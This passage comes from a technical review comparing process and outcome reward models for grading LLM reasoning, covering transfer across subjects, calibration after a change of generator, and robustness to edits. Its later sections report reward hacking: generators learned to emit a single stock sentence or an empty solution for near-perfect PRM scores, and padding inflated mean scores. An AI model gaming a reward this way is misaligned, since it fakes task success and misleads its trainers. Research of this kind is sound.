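In mathematics, they trained on PRM800K's human labels. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM overall, as earlier work would suggest. They then trained on the multi-subject data used for VersaPRM and tested on 2,063 other MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows Best-of-16 accuracy with reward models built on a 14B model. The bottom row is a simple average over the five generators.

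| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
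| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The generative ORM did best with every generator, beating the discriminative PRM by two to five points. The other three kinds performed almost equally well. Lee and colleagues describe the generative PRM as uncompetitive, which is a little harsh. It was about a point behind the discriminative PRM when choosing among four solutions but matched it when choosing among 16, and it did better than both discriminative models with two of the five generators.

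The generative ORM also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law), both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones. Lee and colleagues tested only two generators on these two benchmarks, because the others did worse than random guessing.

The training data covered all 14 MMLU-Pro categories, so this test doesn't show whether a mathematics PRM transfers to law. The shift is mainly in the generator, because all the training solutions came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Lee and colleagues trained and tested on a single category, the discriminative models lost far more accuracy than the generative ones, which suggests that discriminative models depend more on having plenty of data. A discriminative PRM may therefore be a poor choice for a new subject with few training solutions, even if all the labels are right.

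### Why length might hurt PRMs

Lee and colleagues blame the PRMs' results partly on long solutions. The basic argument is that more steps mean more chances to misjudge one. If a PRM misjudges each step with probability 2%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misjudgement in T steps is

$$1 - 0.98^T,$$

which is about 18% for 10 steps and 64% for 50. When the lowest step score decides, one false alarm can be enough to reject a sound solution.

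But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A PRM that misjudges one use of a definition will probably misjudge every step that uses it, and some problems are harder to check than others. Suppose the average rate is still 2% per step, but all the misjudgements occur in one fifth of the solutions, where the rate is 10%. Then the chance that a solution has at least one misjudged step is 13% for 10 steps and 20% for 50. Length still matters, but much less than it would if the errors were independent.

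Misjudging a step doesn't always change the verdict on the whole solution either. If the model flags a correct step as wrong in a solution that is wrong anyway, rejecting the solution is still the right decision.

Lee and colleagues also offer a proof, which concerns the size of the errors. If a PRM multiplies its step scores, the logarithm of the solution score is the sum of the logarithms of the step scores, so the errors in those logarithms add up. The proof assumes that the errors have an average variance of at least σ² per step, that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and that the covariance of closer pairs is no lower than −ρ. Then

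$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\log \hat f - \log f)^2\big] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T,$$

where f̂ is the PRM's solution score and f is the true probability that the solution is correct. For example, with σ = 0.1, no correlation and no consistent bias, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.4 after 10 steps and 2 after 50.

The bound proved for ORMs doesn't grow with length, but the proof assumes that the variance of an ORM's error doesn't depend on length, which is close to assuming the result. An ORM that judges 50 steps at once may well make larger errors than one that judges 10. The theorem for PRMs assumes that scores are multiplied, but the experiments used the minimum.

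The experimental evidence is mixed. When Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by number of steps, both PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs at predicting whether the answer was right on long solutions. They also correlated the average solution length in each category with each reward model's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.40 for the generative ORM and 0.32 for the discriminative ORM. With 14 categories, a correlation needs to be beyond about ±0.53 to be distinguishable from chance, so only the generative PRM's result is clear. The theorem applies equally to the discriminative PRM, but that model's gain hardly changed with length.

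### Filtering that removes long solutions

The generative PRM may have had a more specific problem, because consensus filtering removed many long solutions from its training data. QwQ-32B wrote critiques of the training solutions, and Lee and colleagues kept a critique for the PRM only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. If each verdict matches with probability 95%, a critique of a flawless five-step solution passes 77% of the time, compared with 36% for a 20-step solution. For the ORM, only the final verdict had to match.

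To measure the effect, they compared the lengths of training and test solutions using the Wasserstein distance. Here, that is roughly the average number of steps by which lengths would have to change to make one distribution match the other.

| Training data | Solutions kept | Distance from test lengths | Best-of-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before filtering | 100% | 0.20 | – |
| Generative ORM | 51.1% | 0.53 | 70.0% |
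| Generative PRM | 28.0% | 3.08 | 64.3% |
| Generative PRM, new step labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.0% | 3.27 | 64.8% |
| Generative PRM, looser matching rule | 45.5% | 2.00 | 64.8% |

The effect was largest in engineering, where the filter kept 13.5% of solutions for the PRM and the distance rose from 1.2 to 12.7. So filtering can create a shift in length even when the original training data closely resemble the test data. The same should be true of filters that compare Monte Carlo and judge labels.

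It is less certain that this shift caused the PRM's weaker results. The PRM's gain over majority voting was smaller in categories where the distance was larger (a correlation of −0.63). But the filter removes the most from categories with long solutions, so this may be the same pattern as the correlation with length. The looser rule cut the distance by a third but raised accuracy by just 0.6 points, the same gain as from new labels that slightly increased the distance. The PRM was also trained on only about half as many critiques as the ORM (94,156 against 171,780), which might explain some of the gap.

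In mathematics, the filter had the opposite effect, reducing the distance from 2.8 to 1.6. This is probably because PRM800K's solutions were longer than the test solutions, so removing long ones made the two sets more alike.

### Solutions that correct themselves

Long solutions are also more likely to contain a mistake that the generator later fixes. Suppose the class average solution had a sixth step: "Step 3 lost 20 points, so the total is 2,520 and the average is 84." The final answer is now right, but step 3 is still wrong. If the PRM scores a solution by its lowest step score, the correction can't raise the score above 0.10. That low score is correct for checking whether every step is sound, but unhelpful if the user wants the right answer.

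Lee and colleagues tested how reward models judge "aha" solutions, which contain at least one wrong step but reach the right answer. They used every such solution in ProcessBench, about 15% of the benchmark, and counted a reward model as correct if it accepted the solution. The ORMs did much better than the PRMs, and the larger PRMs did worse than the smaller ones.

Many of these solutions never correct anything and reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the test doesn't show that PRMs fail to recognise self-correction. ProcessBench gives credit for finding the error in such solutions, while this test counts rejecting them as a mistake. A reward model that accepted everything would get a perfect score on this test. The larger PRMs may have done worse because they were better at finding errors.

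The result is odder still because, for these mathematics experiments, Lee and colleagues trained the ORMs to predict whether every step was correct, not whether the answer was right. By that standard, the ORMs should have rejected all the "aha" solutions too.

The ORMs' scores depended on more than the final answer, though. They accepted far fewer solutions when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions.

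Showing the reward model the later steps may be a better way to handle self-correction. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, built a generative PRM that judges each step using the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and all the later steps. In their analysis, a version without the later steps put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases, and adding them cut this to 15.7%. They attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer mistaking a useful detour for an error.

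On ProcessBench as a whole, the benefit looks smaller. The 14B version of GPRM had an average F1 of 75.8, and the 4B version had 74.3, the same as GenPRM-7B, which judges steps without reading ahead. Matching GenPRM is still a good result for a smaller model. But reading ahead adds work when a PRM guides a search, because the generator has to finish each candidate solution before GPRM can judge its next step.

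Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also tested GPRM on Agent Error Bench, which measures how well a model finds the earliest mistake in attempts at household tasks, online shopping and general research questions. GPRM had been trained only on mathematics. The 14B version found the right step in 54.0% of cases and the 4B version in 47.0%, compared with 45.0% for AgentDebug, a GPT-4.1-based method for debugging agents, and 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt.

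This is the most encouraging evidence of transfer from mathematics to a very different task, although the better model still missed almost half of the errors. The comparison doesn't include another mathematics PRM, so it can't show whether reading ahead explains the result. The scores also measure only how many errors the models located, not how often they raised false alarms on sound attempts.

### Are ORMs safer outside mathematics?

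Lee and colleagues recommend generative ORMs for mixed or changing subjects, and their results support this for choosing answers. But the discriminative ORM and PRM were practically tied on MMLU-Pro, so the advantage doesn't come from outcome labels alone. The generative ORM is also prompted to verify the solution step by step, and its written critique provides much of what people want from a PRM without requiring a verdict on each step.

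The comparison also gave the ORMs better labels. A program can check a multiple-choice answer almost perfectly, whereas the step labels came from a judge that will often have been wrong. Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's step labels at random and found that discriminative PRMs are very sensitive to such errors. With the original human labels, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM in their mathematics experiments, as it did in Lightman and colleagues' exams. *ContextPRM*'s results suggest that better training can recover some of the performance PRMs lose in other subjects, but the paper didn't compare its model with an ORM.

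An ORM is therefore the safer choice when a user wants the right answer in a new subject, the training questions have an answer key and the step labels are doubtful. But a generative ORM took about 114 times as long per solution as a discriminative model in Lee and colleagues' tests. An ORM also gives only a single score, so a doctor or a lawyer can't use it to find which step to check. PRMs score each step, but in Pisano and Navigli's tests, the best F1 for finding errors in medicine was 35.5.

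## Do their scores still match the real chance of success after a shift?

Choosing between answers only requires a PRM to rank them in roughly the right order. Deciding whether to keep sampling, switch to a stronger generator or give up on a problem requires the scores to be accurate probabilities, so that a score of 0.8 means about 80% of continuations will reach the right answer. This interpretation applies only to success scores, not to correctness scores.

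### Calibration in ten partial solutions

Scores are calibrated if about 80% of continuations succeed from partial solutions scored 0.8, and the same holds at every other score. Testers estimate the real success rate with rollouts from the generator. Here are ten partial solutions with invented numbers:

| Partial solutions | PRM score | Success rate | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
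| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two usual measures are the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - q_i)^2, \qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar r_b - \bar q_b\right|.$$

Here r is the score, q is the success rate and n is the number of partial solutions. ECE sorts the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares each bin's average score with its average success rate. Each row of the table falls into its own bin. The Brier score is (4 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.16) ÷ 10 = 0.132, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.36. The best value for both is zero.

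This PRM ranks the ten perfectly and is overconfident about all of them. Replacing its scores with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would bring both errors to zero without changing the order. (The order of whole solutions would also stay the same under the minimum or last-score rule, but it could change under the mean or the product.)

The opposite failure is easier to miss. A PRM that gave all ten partial solutions the average success rate, 0.36, would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.044. It would beat the first PRM on both measures but be useless for choosing between solutions. *Know What You Don't Know* warns that a model can get a low ECE by collapsing in this way, so a calibration error is of little use without a measure of ranking.

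Better calibration also doesn't guarantee better choices in real PRMs. *Know What You Don't Know* used PRMs to choose among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, all generated by R1-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. A single attempt was right 75.6% of the time. Choosing with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was badly calibrated, raised this to 86.4%. ReasonEval-7B started out better calibrated, but its choices were right only 62.8% of the time.

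Measured success rates also contain noise. If the true rate is 0.5, eight rollouts give an estimate with a standard error of 0.18. This noise adds 0.03 to the Brier score of even a perfect PRM.

### The PRM's own error and the change of generator

A success score can be wrong because the PRM predicts badly, or because it predicts the success of a different model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two:

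$$r_t - q_t^{\text{new}} = \left(r_t - q_t^{\text{rollout}}\right) + \left(q_t^{\text{rollout}} - q_t^{\text{new}}\right).$$

The first bracket is the PRM's error in predicting the success rate of the rollout model that produced its training labels. The second is the difference between that model's success rate and that of the generator the PRM now scores.

Suppose the PRM scores a step 0.8, the rollout model succeeds from there 60% of the time, and the new generator succeeds 30% of the time. The total error is 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from the PRM and 0.3 from the change of generator. Better training on the same rollout model's labels could remove at most the 0.2.

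The two parts can also partly cancel. If the new generator succeeded 90% of the time, the total error would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the PRM would look better calibrated than it was on its own rollout model. A small total therefore doesn't show that either part is small. To measure each part, a tester needs rollouts from both models, starting from the same partial solutions.

Some of the overestimation before any shift comes from the choice of labels. Hard labels mark a step as correct if any rollout from it succeeds. With eight rollouts and a true success rate of 0.3, a PRM that learned these labels perfectly would give a score of 0.94, which is 0.64 too high. For a PRM trained to judge whether steps are correct, such as Qwen's, some of the overestimation comes from reading its score as a chance of success.

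Qiao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error using problems with images. They trained a PRM on VisualPRM400K but left out one of its component datasets, Geometry3K. On new problems from MathV360K, one of the training sources, the errors were centred on zero but spread out. On Geometry3K, the errors were substantially larger. The success rates in both tests came from VisualPRM400K's own rollouts, so the change of problems explains the difference. Part of the spread on MathV360K is probably noise, since each success rate was estimated from only 16 rollouts.

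They then measured success rates with a weak generator, InternVL2.5-2B. The PRM now overestimated success on familiar geometry problems from UniGeo, and even more on the unfamiliar MathVision set. The UniGeo result is good evidence for the effect of the generator. On MathVision, both the generator and the problems were new, so without rollouts from the original model we can't tell how much each contributed.

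### Six generators on easier and harder problems

*Know What You Don't Know* ran the larger test in mathematics. It used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score partial solutions from six generators on MATH-500 and on the 60 much harder problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives each generator's single-attempt accuracy and the PRM's Brier score before and after a repair described below.

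| Generator | MATH-500 accuracy | Brier before | Brier after | AIME accuracy | Brier before | Brier after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.4% | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.205 | 0.121 | 2.7% | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.161 | 0.089 | 7.8% | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.154 | 0.127 | 9.3% | 0.330 | 0.073 |
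| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.148 | 0.083 | 14.1% | 0.414 | 0.069 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.101 | 0.082 | 8.9% | 0.289 | 0.072 |

Most of the error was overestimation. Scores above the real success rate account for 71% to 92% of the total Brier score on MATH-500 and at least 96% on AIME.

The study concludes that overestimation is worst for weak generators. Consistent with this, the Brier score on MATH-500 falls with each stronger generator. On AIME the trend largely reverses. Llama-3.2-1B, which solves almost none of the problems, has the lowest Brier score, and R1-Qwen-7B, the strongest generator there, has the highest.

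One likely reason is that a very weak generator's attempts at AIME problems look wrong, so the PRM correctly gives many of them low scores, while a stronger generator writes plausible steps that still don't solve the problem. The calibration errors fit this explanation, since they imply an average score of roughly 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. The high scores that the PRM did give Llama-3.2-1B were far too high. When every score range is weighted equally, regardless of how many scores it contains, the calibration error for that generator is 0.49, the worst of the six.

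These errors matter when the score sets the number of samples. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With C = 0.99 and a score of 0.8, the formula gives three samples. If the real success rate is 0.3, three samples have only a 66% chance of including a right answer, and reaching 99% takes 13.

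*Know What You Don't Know* used the PRM's score for the question, before the generator had written anything, to choose how many samples to draw for each problem, up to 64. The unrepaired PRM's scores were so high that this gave about one sample per problem. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B then got 22.8% right, compared with 47.6% when it always used 64 samples. After the repair, it got 46.2% right with 64% as many samples as always using 64.

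### Repair by quantile regression

To make that repair, *Know What You Don't Know* fine-tunes a small part of the PRM on success rates from the generator that it will score. The new version gives three numbers for each partial solution: estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the real rate should exceed nine times out of ten. For the quantile β, the loss is

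$$\beta\,\max(0,\; q - \hat r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\; \hat r - q).$$

With β = 0.1, guessing 0.5 when the measured rate is 0.3 gives a loss of 0.18, while guessing 0.1 gives a loss of 0.02. Training therefore lowers the 10% estimate until it rarely exceeds the measured rate. The sampling rule uses this estimate, but the original score still ranks the finished solutions.

Simpler repairs convert each old score into a new one by a fixed rule. Temperature scaling, for example, uses a single number to adjust how extreme all the scores are. Such methods helped when the PRM consistently overestimated a generator's success, but generally failed on AIME. If a score of 0.9 means a 60% success rate on MATH problems and a 10% rate on AIME problems, no fixed rule can be right for both. A fine-tuned PRM can also use the problem and the steps.

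The low Brier scores on AIME are weaker evidence that the repair transfers beyond its MATH training problems than they seem, because a constant guess can also score well. Always predicting zero gives a Brier score no higher than the average success rate, which for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME should be about 0.03. The repaired PRM scored 0.041. For the other generators, the published figures don't show whether the repaired PRM did better than a constant guess. Sampling based on its scores used 91% to 100% of the maximum number of samples, which suggests that it rated nearly all AIME problems as very hard. That is reasonable for AIME, but it doesn't require distinguishing one AIME problem from another.

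### Repair by optimal transport

Fitting each quantile separately can give impossible results, such as a 90% quantile below the 50% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another while moving values as little as possible. For single numbers, the best map preserves their order, so it matches low scores with low success rates and high scores with high ones. The paper's map also varies with the PRM's internal representation of the partial solution. It gives a complete curve of quantiles that can't cross, and a user can read off any confidence level without retraining.

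The optimal-transport repair depends on the original PRM ranking partial solutions reliably. Ma and colleagues state that it can't recover meaningful estimates from an unreliable signal. When ReasonEval-7B chose among solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 was lower than with a single attempt (75.0% against 79.9%), and the repair worsened ReasonEval-7B's Brier score for that generator from 0.143 to 0.216. But the repair greatly improved its calibration for Llama-3.2-1B, so poor ranking doesn't always make the repair fail.

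With Qwen's PRM, the repair reduced calibration error (ECE) for all six generators. On MATH-500, the remaining ECE was 0.03–0.24, although these figures include problems used to fit the repair. On AIME, ECE for five of the generators fell from 0.56–0.77 to 0.30–0.42. With an average error of 0.30 or more, the score is still far too inaccurate to read as a probability.

These results are hard to reconcile with *Know What You Don't Know*, whose repaired PRM had an ECE below 0.10 on AIME for every generator. Ma and colleagues' version of quantile regression trains only a new output layer, which could explain why it performed worse than the original, but not why the two studies report different errors before any repair. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the unrepaired PRM has an ECE of 0.51 in one study and 0.77 in the other, although Ma and colleagues used the same PRM and the earlier study's published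 data. The two sets of numbers shouldn't go in one table, and how much error remains after a repair is uncertain.

### PRMs that estimate their own reliability

A PRM can also learn to report how sure it is. BetaPRM, the model introduced in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, predicts a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which is high when the model is confident in μ. It learns both from the number of successful rollouts out of 16. Training penalises a confident prediction that doesn't fit the count more heavily than an uncertain one. The standard deviation and the penalised step score are

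$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{\kappa_t+1}}, \qquad \tilde r_t = \mu_t - \lambda\sigma_t,$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Take λ = 1 and a step with μ = 0.8 and κ = 3. Its standard deviation is 0.2, so its penalised score is 0.6. Another step with μ = 0.7 and κ = 83 has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a penalised score of 0.65, which puts it ahead.

In Best-of-16, BetaPRM beat a standard PRM by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. BetaPRM's selection rule for this test included a related penalty, based on the share of steps with a high standard deviation. The two methods differed in both training and selection rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reliability estimate contributed.

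The penalty doesn't correct for a change of generator. BetaPRM learns from one set of rollouts, and nothing in its training loss lowers κ when the new generator is a weaker model. In the earlier case, it could predict the rollout model's 60% success rate exactly and with high confidence, yet still be 0.3 too high for the new generator. On four sets of problems with images, Qiao and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.286 for BetaPRM, slightly worse than the 0.257 for a standard PRM. BetaPRM is a rival to their own method, but they tested it with its official code.

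The BayesianPRM method attaches 20 scoring heads to one model. A small network estimates how reliable each head is on a given partial solution, and a second step then gives more weight to the heads with the lowest scores. This lowered the average ECE to 0.186. With a different generator, Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 0.226 to 0.158.

The second adjustment changes the score only when the heads disagree. With the published setting, two equally trusted heads at 0.8 and 0.6 give a final score of about 0.60. If both heads give 0.8, the score stays at 0.8, even if the new generator's success rate is 0.3. The adjustment can only lower scores, so it makes them less accurate when the new generator is stronger than the rollout model. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it works best when most of the error is overestimation, and that the right strength varies between datasets and generators.

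### What a repair needs, and when it expires

Labels from the generator being tested help more directly. Qiao and colleagues relabelled a fifth of their data with rollouts from that generator, InternVL3-8B, and BayesianPRM's average ECE fell from 0.186 to 0.126. Quantile regression with the same labels reached 0.187, while the three fixed-rule methods had errors between 0.28 and 0.30, no better than an unrepaired PRM. Best-of-16 accuracy with BayesianPRM rose only from 56.5% to 56.8%, as expected if the new labels mostly corrected the level of the scores.

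This kind of repair is valid for only one generator. Suppose a PRM correctly learns to score a step 0.3, and the user then upgrades to a generator that succeeds from there 70% of the time. The score is now 0.4 too low. This error is less harmful than overestimation because it wastes samples without losing answers. For a 99% chance of at least one right answer, the user would draw 13 samples when four would be enough. Switching to a weaker generator would make the PRM overestimate again.

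*Know What You Don't Know* gives a formal guarantee for its sampling rule, but the guarantee doesn't cover a new shift either. With a 99% target and a lower estimate that holds 90% of the time, at least one sample should be right with probability at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. This assumes no limit on the number of samples. It also assumes that the calibration data and the new case are exchangeable, meaning their order could be shuffled without changing the probabilities. Fitting on MATH and testing on AIME breaks that assumption, and so does changing the generator. Low error on AIME would therefore be an empirical finding that isn't guaranteed to hold for the next set of problems.

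Recalibration needs no human step labels, but it needs a lot of sampling. *Know What You Don't Know* used 500 problems with known answers, eight solutions to each, and eight rollouts from every step. Its solutions typically had 20 or more steps, so each generator needed at least 640,000 rollouts. The problems should also resemble the ones the PRM will score, which is difficult when the new problems are proofs with no final answer to check.

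Eight rollouts are also too few to estimate the success rate on very hard problems. They will usually all fail whether the true rate is 1% or 5%, yet a user who wants a 99% chance of at least one right answer needs about 460 samples at 1% and about 90 at 5%.

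## Do they withstand reworded solutions and selection for high scores?

A PRM's score can also change because of how a solution is written, even when the problem and the reasoning stay the same. Paired-edit tests look for this by changing one thing in a solution and comparing the solution scores:

$$\Delta R = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original}).$$

ΔR should be close to zero if the edit changes only the wording, and clearly negative if it breaks the logic. The tester doesn't need step labels, but does need to check that each edit changed the solution as intended.

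### Rewording and broken logic

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) presents PRM-BiasBench, a set of ProcessBench items that GPT-4o edited in eight ways. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and people inspected pairs of original and edited items whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The table shows the average score change for two 7B PRMs, using the minimum step score for Qwen's and the last step score for Skywork's.

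| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Logic kept* | | |
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Logic broken* | | |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
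| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording changed most scores by less than 0.1, so neither PRM seems to care much about phrasing or wordiness.

Tiwari and colleagues report that the two PRMs failed on different kinds of broken solutions. Skywork's PRM reliably gave lower scores to solutions paired with the wrong question, typically by about 0.8, while Qwen's scores stayed high. When a false assumption was added to a step, Qwen's PRM often lowered the score by a full point but missed many cases, and Skywork's scores changed little.

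Their averages support the second contrast but not the first. With the wrong question, Qwen's score fell further on average than Skywork's. Skywork's average change was −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. These averages conflict with the description, so it's unclear which PRM handles a mismatched question better.

The weak reaction to false assumptions may not be a failure either. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, and a false assumption that later steps don't use needn't make the right answer less likely.

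### Extra steps and a different order

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, instead inserted steps that restate earlier ones, moved steps that don't depend on each other, or added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". They tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error, and scored each solution by its mean step score.

The table shows the correlation between score and correct answers before the edits, how much it dropped after them, and how many solutions' scores rose by more than 10%.

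| PRM | Correlation before | Drop, extra steps | Drop, new order | Score raised, extra steps | Score raised, new order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

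The added phrases lowered the correlation by at most 0.02. Extra steps and a new order lowered it much more, so the stability Tiwari and colleagues found for wording doesn't extend to changes in a solution's structure. RLHFlow's PRM looks stable mainly because its scores had little connection with right answers even before the changes.

As with calibration, scores can be too high and still rank solutions correctly. By contrast, extra steps lowered the average score from Math-Shepherd's PRM by only 0.027 but made its scores much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

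Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's PRMs were the most sensitive to step order. Both give success scores, which can reasonably change somewhat with reordering because the chance of finishing a solution depends on the steps already written. Some reorderings also broke the reasoning. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and rejected 11.3% of the reordered ones and 3.6% of those with extra steps. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid edits they found, but similar ones probably remain among the unchecked solutions.

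### How padding raises the mean

The mean explains much of the effect of extra steps. Suppose a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Its mean is 0.7 and its minimum is 0.1. Four more steps at 0.95 raise the mean to 0.825, although the bad step is still there, and leave the minimum at 0.1. In general, adding m steps with an average score of ū to k steps with an average of r̄ changes the mean by

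$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r).$$

Padding therefore raises the mean whenever the added steps score above the old average. This is easiest when a solution contains an error, because the error has lowered the average.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) looked for edits that make a right answer wrong and still raise the score. It tried 45 edits on each of 107 correct GSM8K solutions with Qwen's 7B PRM. When a solution's score was the mean of its step scores, 44 edits succeeded, and the largest gain was 0.294. When it was the minimum, only one did. A separate test used simpler edits, including some that corrupted the calculation without padding. Only edits that involved padding raised the mean score.

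Serious cases were uncommon even under the mean. Eighteen of the 107 problems had at least one successful edit, but only four had a gain above 0.1. An RLHFlow PRM had hundreds of successful edits, but none gained more than 0.005. Counting successful edits without considering the size of their gains would make the RLHFlow PRM look like the more vulnerable of the two.

An edit can also raise a solution's minimum step score by rewriting or removing the lowest-scoring step. On MATH-500, 19 edits raised the minimum, by at most 0.020, while 41 edits raised the mean, by up to 0.232.

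### Why selection is a shift

Choosing the highest-scoring solution favours solutions whose scores are too high. In an invented example, a generator solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts. The PRM scores correct solutions 0.9 and most wrong ones 0.3, but 2% of all attempts are wrong solutions that it scores 0.95. A test on ordinary solutions would rarely include one of these, but best-of-N picks one whenever the sample contains one.

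| N | Chosen solution is overrated | Chosen solution is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 8 | 15% | 49% |
| 64 | 73% | 27% |
| 256 | 99% | under 1% |

The PRM, the generator and the problem are the same in every row. A modest amount of selection helps a lot, but more does harm. The turning point depends on how often the PRM badly overrates a wrong solution, and it may lie beyond any practical N. Lightman and colleagues' PRM extended its lead over the ORM as they raised N towards 1,860.

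Reinforcement learning selects more strongly for high scores because the generator learns to produce whatever scores well, so overrated solutions are no longer rare. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports this in agents trained with a PRM that had learned from 10,000 rollouts. The PRM's reward kept rising during training, while the agents' success rate peaked and then fell. The suggested causes are that the agents had moved too far from the PRM's training data and that the PRM had learned from too few rollouts.

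### High reward, few right answers

Tiwari and colleagues report a more extreme divergence, with PRM rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%. These figures combine two training runs, both using the small generator Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, AIME 2024 problems, and the PRM's score as the only reward.

- With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3–4%.
- With Qwen's 7B PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The generator had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop.

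The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a peak of 3–4% is about one right answer. A generator this small rarely solves such problems, so any reward has few right solutions to reinforce, and accuracy might have stayed low even with a perfect PRM. Tiwari and colleagues don't compare this generator with one rewarded for right answers. The runs do show that a generator can get near-perfect scores without solving the problems.

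They also tested reworded versions of the Skywork-trained generator's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording cut it to 0.472. They attribute this drop, 43% of the gain, to style. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the scores given by Skywork's larger PRM by only 0.02 on average. The PRMs differ in size, but the contrast suggests that a paired-edit test on ordinary solutions can miss a weakness that a generator learns to exploit in training.

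Deliberately optimised attacks can also raise the scores of flawed solutions, although some PRMs resist them much better than others.

### When training on PRM scores works

Training on PRM scores can also raise accuracy. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained three Qwen generators of 1.5B and 7B parameters with a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. But when the generator was rewarded for the sum of future step scores, as reinforcement learning usually does, training collapsed almost immediately. In one example, the sum favoured the opening steps, which planned the solution and scored well, over the steps that tried to carry it out, so a generator trained this way learns to plan without solving.

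When Cheng and colleagues used the minimum step score instead, they matched the accuracy of training on verified answers in 30% as many training steps. But generators still exploited the PRM by writing a single step or nothing. Under the minimum, padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its score, but leaving things out can, since a solution that makes no claims contains no wrong step. The sentence that received 1.0 from Qwen's PRM was also scored using the minimum. A correctness score therefore needs a separate check that the solution is complete.

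Gadetsky and colleagues used the same minimum-based method to compare their PRM, trained without labels, with one trained from the same base model on PRM800K's human labels. They trained the generators on the harder MATH problems.

| Generator | PRM with human labels | PRM without labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
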